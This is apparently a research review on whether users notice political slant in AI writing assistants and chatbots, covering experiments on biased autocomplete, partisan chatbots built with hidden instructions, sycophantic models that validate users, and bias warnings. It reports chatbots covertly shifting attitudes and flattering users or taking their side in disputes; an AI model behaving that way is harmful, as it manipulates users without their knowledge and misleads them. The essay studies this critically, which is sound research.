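The researchers waited until after the writing task to ask participants what they had thought before it, because they worried that asking earlier would make people feel committed to their first answer. But people whose opinions have changed often remember having held the new opinion all along, and the assistant shifted these recalled opinions by 14% of a standard deviation. Some of the users counted as agreeing with the assistant may therefore have been persuaded by it during the task.

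A rough calculation suggests this explains only a little of the gap. Suppose half the participants started on each side. A shift of 0.14 SD would then move about 6% of all participants across the middle. Even if none of those people noticed any slant, counting them on their original side would change the result from 10% versus 30% to about 11% versus 26%.

The wording of the question is a bigger problem, because it asked participants whether the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", which are two different things. Users who agree with a one-sided suggestion may say yes because it seems reasonable to them, while those who disagree may say no because they find the argument poor. Both would widen the gap even if the two groups were equally good at seeing which way the suggestions leaned. Asking which side the suggestions favoured, and by how much, would avoid this.

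Without a balanced assistant for comparison, users' sensitivity to slant (d′) is also unknown. If 10% of the users who disagreed would have objected to a balanced assistant, their observed rate of 30% would give a d′ of about 0.76. If 25% would have objected, d′ would be only 0.15. For users who agreed, the reference-point model predicts more complaints about a balanced assistant than about one on their own side, so a false-alarm rate above 10% would not be surprising.

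One flaw may instead have narrowed the measured gap. The assistant's slant was weaker when it finished a sentence that the writer had begun, presumably because a sentence that starts by attacking social media is hard to finish with praise. People who disagreed with the assistant would have begun more such sentences, so they probably saw milder suggestions. If they reported more slant despite seeing less of it, the gap for equally slanted text would be wider than 20 points.

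### Checking whether you agree

Bhat and colleagues' interviews also suggest why so few people noticed. Writers usually start by searching their memory for something to say. The assistant often offered a suggestion before they had finished thinking, and they switched to deciding whether they agreed with it. Many accepted suggestions that roughly matched their views, or at least didn't contradict them. Two people said that after several sentences they began to trust the assistant and pressed tab to accept suggestions without reading them to the end.

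Checking for agreement is a poor way to detect slant, because each suggestion can be true and easy to agree with while the selection is one-sided. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted points about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". A few people did notice the slant. One, who disagreed with an assistant that favoured social media, remarked on how positive the suggestions were and thought there was an agenda behind them.

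Bhat and colleagues then sorted the text from 1,291 of the 2023 sessions into 20 topics. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text people wrote with it. The effect went beyond accepted text, as people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words.

That last figure may exaggerate the effect, since the assistant continues whatever the user is typing. Someone already writing about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more reliable evidence, and it also shows an effect. People with the critical assistant wrote more about harms than the control group did, and people with the favourable one wrote more about benefits.

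### Two further experiments

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested the effect again in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the design of both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some had no help. Others used an assistant built on GPT-3.5 that favoured testing and offered about 24 words at a time. A third group read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those with no help. The list had a weaker effect.

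Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant works partly by getting people to put its views into their own writing. The comparison with the list supports this, but a simpler explanation is also possible. The assistant's users may have paid more attention to the arguments because a suggestion at the cursor is harder to ignore than a list. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing people the same suggestions at the same moments without letting them accept any or write about the topic.

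Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. Because these people chose to accept nothing, they may differ from the control group in other ways. In the 2023 experiment, though, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less. If that was also true here, the people who accepted nothing probably started further from the assistant's position than average, and comparing them with the whole control group would understate their shift. The shift fits Bhat and colleagues' finding that suggested topics turn up in text people write themselves.

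In the second experiment, 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, built on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. The researchers had measured everyone's attitudes weeks earlier, so they didn't have to rely on participants' memory. People who used the assistant moved towards its position, while the control group didn't move. Measuring attitudes beforehand would also allow a much cleaner comparison of how often users notice a slant when they agree with it and when they disagree.

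Most people again missed the slant. Roughly three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and Dolan reports that most people rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them. Many people feel strongly about the death penalty, so this answers the possible objection that people missed the slant in the 2023 study because they didn't feel strongly about social media. But the question still combines reasonableness with balance, and the groups without an assistant can't show how many people would have objected to a balanced one.

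### The warnings that failed

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others right after. Neither approach reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, which had expected a warning to help because similar measures had worked against misinformation.

If people were influenced only because they failed to notice the slant, telling them about it should have helped. That it didn't is weaker evidence against this explanation than it first appears, because a writer can remember the warning, check each suggestion, agree with it and decide that the warning doesn't apply. That writer still hasn't noticed the slant, so the experiment doesn't show much about what noticing would have done. The warning's wording also matters, and accounts of it differ. Dolan describes an explicit warning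 about bias, while Science News compares it to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which most people have learned to ignore.

The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from the warnings. If the participants were split evenly between a control group, an unwarned group and the two warned groups, each group had about 270 people, and the difference between any two groups has a margin of error of roughly 0.17 SD, or somewhat less after adjusting for earlier attitudes. Warnings have worked elsewhere, for example in a classification task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, so the failure here may have something to do with writing. Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning might need to appear next to the suggestions as people write.

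### Why writing might change the writer's mind

Williams-Ceci gives Dolan three possible explanations. The first is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. A writer who has argued for fracking might relieve it by deciding that fracking isn't so bad. The second is self-perception, which doesn't require discomfort. People who are unsure of their opinion infer it from what they wrote. The third is biased scanning. Writing about one side brings its arguments to mind, and they are still the easiest to think of when the writer answers the survey question.

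A large replication of an older experiment helps to choose between them. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) had 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write either an essay against their own view or a neutral one. They reminded some of those arguing against their own view that taking part was voluntary, and simply told the others to write. Arguing against their own view shifted people's attitudes compared with writing a neutral essay, but the reminder made no significant difference.

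Dissonance theory predicts more change among people who feel free to refuse, because they can't blame the researcher for what they wrote. Self-perception theory should predict the same, since an essay written under orders reveals little about its author. Biased scanning predicts no difference, because both groups think up the same arguments. The result fits biased scanning best, but the other two theories could still hold if the reminder didn't change how free people felt.

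Dissonance is also hard to apply to writing assistants, because Bhat and colleagues' participants mostly accepted suggestions they could agree with and so had little conflict to resolve. Self-perception is harder to dismiss, because *The cognitive impact of past behavior* found that information about people's past behaviour affected their attitudes directly, apart from any effect on the consequences they expected.

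Greenwald (1975) proposed a test that would help to separate dissonance from self-perception, since the two theories make opposite predictions when people have their original opinion clearly in mind. Dissonance should grow because the conflict is more obvious, while self-perception should weaken because people who know what they think don't need to infer it. Just before users write with an assistant, researchers could remind half of them of the opinion they gave weeks earlier. But a reminder might also bring a person's own arguments to mind, so a smaller shift would be evidence against dissonance without showing which of the other two explanations is right.

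### When noticing might not help

Noticing the slant should also have different effects under the three explanations. Under dissonance or self-perception, a writer who notices can attribute the text to the assistant, which removes the discomfort or makes the text a poor guide to the writer's own opinion. Under biased scanning, knowing where an argument came from doesn't make it harder to remember. The failed warnings are therefore further weak evidence for biased scanning, provided that the warned writers did notice the slant.

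Even under the other two explanations, writers would have to be willing to blame the assistant, and Bhat and colleagues found that writers felt fully in control because they could always edit or delete. That feeling may make things worse. In *Re-Examining the Agentic Shift*, people who had just felt strongly in control were harder to persuade directly but easier to persuade with arguments they produced themselves. *Quick question or intensive inquiry* adds, from earlier research, that people are less likely to notice and correct for information they generate themselves than information from outside. They also feel no urge to resist it, since nobody seems to be restricting their choice. Both papers study self-persuasion without an AI, and text that a writer has half accepted from an assistant may fall somewhere between self-generated and outside information.

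In the closest parallel, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) secretly altered participants' answers to political questions and then showed them the altered versions. Participants corrected only half of the altered answers. Their attitudes moved towards the false answers and were still different a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people who had also given arguments for the answers. People with better analytical skills made more corrections, but people who were more involved in politics did not. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured attitudes only shortly after the writing, so the 2018 results give some reason to think that an assistant's effect could last. However, participants in the 2018 experiment believed that the answers had been their own from the start.

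People's attitudes may shift to match what they did even if they don't remember doing it. In *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, patients with amnesia changed their attitudes after making a choice as much as other people did. However, the task involved choosing between options rather than writing. Some of the apparent change may also not have been real, because a choice can reveal a preference that the first rating measured badly.

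Writers may also see a distortion and accept it anyway. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write political opinions with and without AI. The AI made writers seem more opinionated, among other distortions. Writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text when they knew about them, perhaps because it also made them seem more competent.

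Other people then read the text. Röttger and colleagues found that readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and that AI writing was more persuasive when the AI distorted more. A reader who takes such a text for a neighbour's own opinion doesn't know there is an AI to be suspicious of. If many people in a community write with the same assistant, its slant could start to look like the community's usual view, and so shift the reference point of members who have never used it. To test this, researchers would have to ask readers what they think the usual view in their group is, before and after they read the assisted posts, and record the answers separately from the readers' own opinions.

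## Chatbots that share or oppose the user's politics

Someone using a chatbot can choose the questions, ask for the other side and argue back, whereas a writing assistant offers suggestions unprompted. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a partisan chatbot still influences people despite this control. They had 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans talk with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but not that it might be biased.

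The researchers created the slant by adding hidden text to each message. They checked it with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire on economic and social issues. The neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, the conservative version on 6%, and the liberal version on none.

### Unfamiliar topics and a city budget

In one task, people questioned the chatbot to learn about two obscure topics, one that liberals usually support (multifamily housing or the Lacey Act of 1900) and one that conservatives usually support (covenant marriage or a unilateral foreign policy). They gave their opinion on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. The table converts Fisher and colleagues' regression coefficients into odds ratios, which compare the odds of moving further towards the chatbot's side with the odds for people who used the neutral version.

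| Participants | Chatbot | Conservative topics | Liberal topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | Liberal | 2.3 | 1.0 (not significant) |
| Democrats | Conservative | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Republicans | Liberal | 2.2 | 0.8 (not significant) |
| Republicans | Conservative | 1.2 (not significant) | 4.1 |

Chatbots that opposed users' politics shifted their views in three of four cases. Republicans who used a conservative chatbot barely changed their views on conservative topics, probably because many already agreed and had little room to shift further.

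The liberal chatbot had no extra effect on liberal topics because the neutral one, despite refusing to take sides, had already moved both parties in the liberal direction. The two largest numbers in the table compare the conservative chatbot with this neutral one, so they are probably larger than they would be in a comparison with a truly balanced source.

In the other task, people played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final decision. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7, and gave 5.5 more to veterans and 3.0 more to safety. Republicans with the liberal chatbot took 6.6 points from safety and 1.8 from veterans, and gave 5.0 more to education and 3.4 more to welfare. In both cases about 8.4% of the budget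 changed hands. (These are changes from people's own first proposals. Some of them, such as the Democrats' increase for safety, don't differ significantly from the change in the neutral group.)

Fisher and colleagues write in their discussion section that people shifted even more when the chatbot shared their politics. Their results don't support this well, since the largest budget changes came from chatbots with opposing politics.

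The researchers also used GPT-4 to label how the chatbots argued in the budget conversations. The three versions used much the same persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values or authority, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.07). But the conservative version talked more about security, and the liberal version more about fairness. A user watching for persuasion techniques would therefore have found about as many in the neutral chatbot as in the two slanted ones.

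### Half of the users recognised the bias

After both tasks, Fisher and colleagues asked people whether the model was biased. Of those who had used a slanted version, 54% said it likely or definitely was, and the figure was the same for Democrats and Republicans. That share is much higher than the 10% and 30% who objected to Jakesch and colleagues' writing assistant, but a direct question about bias may prompt suspicions that people didn't have while chatting.

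There is again no false-alarm rate to compare it with. The researchers were interested only in bias that people missed, so they kept everyone from the neutral group in the analysis regardless of their answers. d′ would be about 0.6 if 30% of the neutral group also thought their chatbot was biased, but only 0.2 if 45% did.

The 54% also combines people whose chatbot agreed with them and people whose chatbot didn't. The reference-point model from the first section gave notice rates of 13% and 69% for two such groups, which average 41%. An overall figure near half is therefore consistent with a very large gap between the groups or with no gap.

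People who recognised the bias moved about as much as people who didn't, with no significant difference in any condition. This is only weak evidence that noticing offers no protection. Participants weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias, and being persuaded may itself make a person less inclined to call the chatbot biased. The groups were also small. Each slanted chatbot had about 47 users from each party, of whom perhaps 25 noticed. A comparison of 25 people with 22 has a margin of error of almost 0.6 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a protective effect of 0.5. In Werner and colleagues' larger shopping experiment, steering worked somewhat better on people who didn't notice it.

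Knowledge of AI seemed to help a little. About 32% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said they knew more about AI than the general population. Among Democrats, this knowledge had a significant coefficient of −0.79 on conservative topics, and two results in the budget task were borderline (p = 0.09 and p = 0.08). Fisher and colleagues call this a hypothesis for further research because knowledge wasn't randomised, though elsewhere in the paper they recommend AI education based on it.

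The coefficient of −0.79 may not measure protection. The researchers describe adding AI knowledge to the regression as a control variable. If they did only that, the coefficient means that Democrats who knew more about AI moved further in the liberal direction whichever chatbot they used. They would then have been more resistant to the conservative chatbot but more susceptible to the liberal one. A better test of protection would be whether knowledge shrinks the gap between people who used the two slanted versions.

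### Accurate summaries of obscure events

Fisher and colleagues instructed their chatbots to take sides. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) also tested a model's default slant. The researchers gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. The accounts came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote with its default framing, a liberal framing or a conservative one. All of GPT-4o's accounts were factually accurate.

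Readers then answered questions about related current issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. Their average answers, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), were as follows.

| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 SD |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 SD |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 SD |

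The default summaries therefore had about half the effect of deliberately liberal ones. Shu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o tended to frame a range of similar events in a liberal way, even with simpler instructions. The experiment shows only that GPT-4o's account is to the left of Wikipedia's, so someone who thinks Wikipedia leans right could call the default summary balanced.

The article reports no measure of whether readers noticed the framing, which makes its results by ideology hard to interpret. The liberal framing moved conservatives (by 0.19 points) about as much as liberals (0.21). The conservative framing moved only conservatives significantly (by 0.17), and a Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence that it had no effect on liberals.

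Perhaps liberals recognised the conservative framing and discounted it, while conservatives missed the liberal framing. Shu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that instructions to write conservatively conflicted with the model's own tendencies and weakened the text. If the first explanation is correct, asking readers which way each account leaned would have shown that liberals noticed the conservative slant more often than conservatives noticed the liberal one.

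Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that the effects were modest and that the team would probably have found none for a famous event like the September 11 attacks. Fisher and colleagues also chose obscure topics. This probably makes people easier to persuade and may make slant harder to notice, because a reader who has never heard of the Seattle strike doesn't know what a balanced account of it would include.

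### A slant that follows the user

A partisan chatbot leans the same way for everyone, so its slant is congenial to some users and uncongenial to others, while a sycophantic chatbot is congenial to all users because it leans whichever way each one does. In the reference-point model, s then always equals m, so people should complain less about a sycophantic chatbot than about a balanced one.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026) describes their designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate the person's view, told it to question that view, or gave it no special instructions. A control group chatted about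 dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics. The third added Claude and Gemini and varied whether the chatbot offered facts.

People viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The direction of this gap fits the relative hostile media effect. But viewing the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased is a clearer mistake than those in the news experiments, because the researchers had built in the slant. People were arguably right about the disagreeable chatbots, which were also instructed to favor one side.

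The chatbots also changed opinions slightly. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions didn't significantly change how extreme people's attitudes were.

The third experiment separated the effects of validation from those of facts. People who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who used the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

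Users tend to notice flattery, which is a problem for anyone hoping they will learn to spot sycophancy. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), users often said they had recognised sycophancy in ChatGPT from its superlative praise. If a company removed the praise but kept the one-sided facts, users would lose their main clue, and the facts would still make their attitudes more extreme.

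### Quarrels, and a chatbot that takes your side

A sycophantic chatbot can also take the user's side in a personal dispute. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, people imagined being someone a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, and read an AI reply that either took that person's side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat.

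The sycophantic replies made people feel more in the right, by 2.07 and 1.55 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.03 in the real ones. They also made people less willing to apologise or make amends (by 0.49 points for real disputes). When people wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those whose replies hadn't taken their side. Much of the sycophantic model's slant came from omission, because its messages seldom included how the other person might see things.

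In the 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to search participants' written reflections for remarks that the AI was objective or unbiased. They found such remarks in 7% of reflections on the sycophantic model and 8% of reflections on the other model, with no significant difference (p = 0.18). The *Science* article says that participants "frequently" described sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest, but "frequently" seems too strong a word for 7%.

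This appears to contradict Rathje and colleagues, who found a large difference between agreeing and disagreeing chatbots, but the measures are very different. Hardly anyone volunteers that a chatbot is objective, so a count of such remarks misses most of the people who think so. Even with 800 people in each condition, the difference between 7% and 8% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, which is large relative to such small percentages. A count of people who called the chatbot *biased* might also have given a different result.

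The researchers had also slanted the comparison model in the live chats, instructing it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". So people called two models with opposite slants objective about equally often. They may be more open to criticism of their behaviour than of their politics, because many people ask for advice on a quarrel to find out whether they were wrong.

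Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. People may therefore find support in a chatbot's even-handed reply, much as Gunther and Schmitt's partisans did in the even-handed student essay, but nobody seems to have tested this with political answers.

In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, people who saw the adviser as more objective were also more affected by sycophancy, feeling a further 0.72 points more in the right. This fits the idea that slant has more influence when it goes unnoticed, but people convinced by the reply would also be likely to call it objective. In the same experiment, people who were told that a human had written the reply trusted it more than people who thought an AI had written it, but sycophancy influenced both groups about equally.

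### What ordinary chatbots do

Most of these experiments used chatbots instructed to be unusually agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied a chatbot designed to behave like an ordinary consumer product. They gave each of about 1,500 people ten tasks from a set of 30, such as splitting money with a stranger, choosing investments or judging a policy. People said which way they were leaning, then either talked to the chatbot or went straight to their decision.

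The chatbot was clearly slanted towards the user. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's initial leaning. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument was on the user's side.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 SD closer together after talking to the chatbot than those who made their decisions alone. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart. A version instructed to be more sycophantic weakened the convergence, but didn't push people significantly further apart than having no chat.

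Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect a certain amount of sycophancy and correct for it. Suppose an honest adviser would rate an option 4 out of 10, but the chatbot says 6 because the user likes it. A user who expects this subtracts two points and gets back to 4. If a more sycophantic chatbot says 8, the same user still subtracts two points and ends up at 6. People can therefore learn from a chatbot whose slant they expect, but slant beyond that misleads them. Frequent AI users' views converged more than infrequent users' did, which fits this account.

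A simpler possibility is that someone leaning towards an option may have thought of very few arguments against it, so a conversation in which 38% of the points are on the other side could still be more balanced than their own thinking. The opposing arguments might then matter more than the supporting ones, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign of that. This isn't decisive, because they didn't randomise which arguments each person heard. They also infer the correction from people's choices, and users might make it without being able to say that the chatbot was slanted.

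These results are easier to reconcile with Rathje and colleagues' than they first appear, because that study also found no significant increase in extremity from the model without special instructions. This finding may not hold for every task, however. Conlon and Schwardmann note that Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, found evidence that using AI can strengthen confirmation bias in a classic puzzle about discovering a hidden rule.

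How much people like a sycophantic chatbot also depends on what they compare it with. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred a sycophantic chatbot to one that took the other side, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of a more recent model, GPT-5.4-mini, with 200 people discussing policy. Participants rated the version that prioritized accuracy as less trustworthy, respectful and satisfying than the ordinary one. Their ratings of the ordinary and sycophantic versions didn't differ significantly.

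The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 54.8% for the accurate version and 89.5% for the most sycophantic. So people may have come to see a fairly agreeable chatbot as normal and a less agreeable one as unusual. But the study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed real differences between the ordinary and sycophantic versions.

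### Missing the slant or agreeing with it

Someone who calls a sycophantic chatbot unbiased may not have noticed that it took their side, or may have noticed and thought their side was right. A person who believes the evidence for gun control is overwhelming won't think a chatbot is biased for mostly citing that evidence, just as they wouldn't think it biased for saying the earth is round. Conlon and Schwardmann's account also includes people who notice the slant, think it is unjustified and adjust for it.

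A single rating of how objective the chatbot seemed, like the one Ibrahim and colleagues used to test warnings about sycophancy, mixes these together. Separate questions would measure each one. The table shows the expected answers after a conversation in which 62% of the arguments favoured the user.

| Question | Doesn't see the slant | Sees it and thinks it correct | Sees it and discounts it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
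| Which side did the chatbot favour? | Neither | Mine | Mine |
| What share of its arguments were for your side? | About 50% | About 62% | About 62% |
| Did that fairly reflect the evidence? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would someone on the other side call it biased? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

The question about shares is especially useful because it has a right answer, so researchers can pay people for close answers. Payment would discourage people from saying "balanced" just to defend a chatbot they liked. Researchers would also need to ask users of a balanced chatbot the same question, in case people tend to guess 50% whatever they have read.

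Existing evidence suggests that some people don't notice when a chatbot is sycophantic. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people solved problems with both a more and a less sycophantic chatbot, and most couldn't tell the two styles apart. Five noticed slight differences but attributed them to things like formatting, tone or depth of explanation. The tasks were demanding, however, so participants may have paid little attention to the chatbot's manner.

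Users can't always tell whether a chatbot agrees with them. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested a chatbot that spoke for the user's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the user. When asked whether it had mostly agreed or disagreed, 73.4% of people gave the intended answer, with a range of 53.6% to 96.5% across the four conditions. Some of the other answers may have been correct, if the chatbot didn't follow its instructions.

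People can recognise sycophancy when a questionnaire describes it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones. In conversations about moral questions, ratings of "uncritical agreement" averaged 4.36 for the highly sycophantic chatbots and 2.39 for the less sycophantic ones. Researchers could give such a questionnaire to people who have just called a chatbot unbiased. If they also rate it high on uncritical agreement, they noticed that it was agreeing with them uncritically but didn't count that as bias.

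Even a very attentive user can't establish from one conversation that a chatbot is sycophantic. A chatbot that always agrees with its user and one that honestly favours gun control might give a supporter of gun control exactly the same answer. Their answers would differ only when someone with another opinion asked. Some users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* had realised this and tested ChatGPT by pretending to be a different person or framing the same question another way. An experiment could make this comparison for all its participants by showing them what the chatbot had told someone on the other side. Those who had thought the chatbot was simply right should then lose confidence in it, while those who had already been discounting its agreement should be less surprised.

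### Own opinion, party and what other people think

We can learn little about community norms from these studies. Fisher and colleagues divided people by party, which reflects both what someone believes and whom they identify with. Rathje and colleagues used chatbots that responded to each person's own opinion.

Cheng and colleagues come closer, because they used a community's verdict as the standard. The 11 AI models they tested took the user's side in 51% of disputes where Reddit users had judged that person to be in the wrong. But the participants who imagined themselves in such disputes didn't know the verdict, so their answers can't show whether knowing it would have led them to find the AI's reply slanted.

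Conlon and Schwardmann's design has most of what is needed to test whether people judge a chatbot's slant partly against the view they think is common. After each decision, they asked people to guess what fraction of other participants had chosen a similar option, and paid for accurate guesses. Researchers could add a question about which side the chatbot favoured, then compare people with the same leaning who differ in whether they think others share it. If people do judge slant this way, those who think they are in the minority should notice more of a sycophantic chatbot's slant.

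## Telling people that a chatbot is biased

People learn what to think of a chatbot partly from others. Republicans hear that AI is "woke", and Democrats hear that technology executives have grown too close to Donald Trump. An experiment can imitate this by telling one group that a chatbot is biased, telling another group nothing, and giving both a chatbot with the same instructions. Any difference in how the groups react must then come from what they were told.

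### A chatbot on the other side

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran such an experiment with 2,144 Americans. Each held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. They discussed one of these beliefs with GPT-4.1 for three rounds. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

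Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that AI systems can still be biased despite companies' efforts. The rest, whether Republican or Democrat, read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of this last group also saw true facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, such as his donations to the other side, and a photograph of him with one of its leaders.

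The table gives the average change in agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4. The figure for the message that named no side comes from the regression results in DiGiuseppe and Robison's preprint.

| Message before the conversation | Change in agreement | Persuasion lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −1.20 | |
| Bias, no side named | about −1.17 | 2% (not significant) |
| Biased against your party, light version | −0.93 | 23% |
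| Biased against your party, heavy version | −0.86 | 28% |

Among people who had strongly held the mistaken belief, 34.4% reversed their view when they saw no warning, compared with 22.1% when they saw the heavy warning. Even with the heavy warning, nearly three-quarters of the average effect remained. People can distrust a source and still learn from it, as the rational reader does in the news example.

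After the conversation, the researchers asked participants which way ChatGPT leaned. Without a message, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say it was biased against their party. Both party warnings made people in both parties more likely to say so, and left no significant difference between the parties. This increase doesn't show that people saw slant in the answers, because the question came after the warning and some may have repeated what they had read. The loss of persuasion was somewhat larger among Democrats, but not significantly so (p = 0.40).

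The warnings also changed how people behaved in the conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison had another AI model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which person was more argumentative or dismissive. People who had read the heavy warning wrote more and argued back more, but there was little sign that they were more dismissive. Arguing back may have protected them, or it may be what people do when they are already unconvinced. Giving some warned people a finished conversation to read, with no chance to reply, would help distinguish these two explanations.

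It is less clear that people corrected for the particular bias they had been warned about. A Republican who favoured rent control would have heard ChatGPT argue against it, which is the usual conservative position. If that person thought ChatGPT leaned left, the argument should have seemed more credible because it went against the supposed bias. But the warnings reduced persuasion even when DiGiuseppe and Robison took into account whether the mistaken belief matched the person's party, so people seem to have trusted ChatGPT less overall.

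If the economists are right, the warning therefore made people less willing to accept a true correction. It also lowered their general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 SD and their willingness to use ChatGPT to challenge their own opinions by 0.20 SD. People did have a reason to be on their guard, since the chatbot had been instructed to persuade. But the warning was about party bias, and nothing in the chatbot's instructions favoured a party.

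### Foreign chatbots and partisan fact-checkers

A label can also link a chatbot to a rival group without mentioning bias. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, told 403 Americans that they would talk to a model from either an American company ("DiscoveryAI") or a Chinese one ("ZhengheAI"). Both models were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the person's view on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid.

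Before the conversation, people trusted the Chinese model's intentions less (by 0.26 SD), but not its competence. Afterwards, they didn't rate it significantly less objective. They argued back about as much, and their attitudes changed about as much. The researchers had excluded anyone who couldn't recall the model's name and country, so these results weren't due to people missing the label.

However, the experiment was small enough to have missed an effect like DiGiuseppe and Robison's. Attitudes moved by 10.4 points on a 100-point scale, and a 28% loss of that movement would be about 3 points. The equivalence test rules out only differences of more than about 5 points between the labels. A Bayesian analysis favours no difference by about 12 to 1, but its approximation compares no difference with an alternative that gives a lot of weight to large effects, so it is not strong evidence against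 a small one.

*Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026) tests in China whether the hostile media effect extends to chatbots that correct climate misinformation framed as rivalry between countries. The correction comes from either a foreign or a domestic AI, with or without evidence, and there is a separate control group. Varying the evidence is useful because people might object to a foreign correction only when they have nothing but the source to go on. Evidence should then narrow the gap between the two chatbots, unless people read the evidence as propaganda too.

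However, a comparison of foreign and domestic AI can combine two effects. Cheng (2026), in *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, argues that the same nationalist feelings can make people reject foreign technology and support their own country's. If people judge the two chatbots differently, they could be suspicious of the foreign one, indulgent towards the domestic one, or both. Only a third chatbot of unstated origin would separate the two effects. Indulgence is the bigger problem for anyone worried about unnoticed slant, because it would lead people to overlook slant in their own country's AI.

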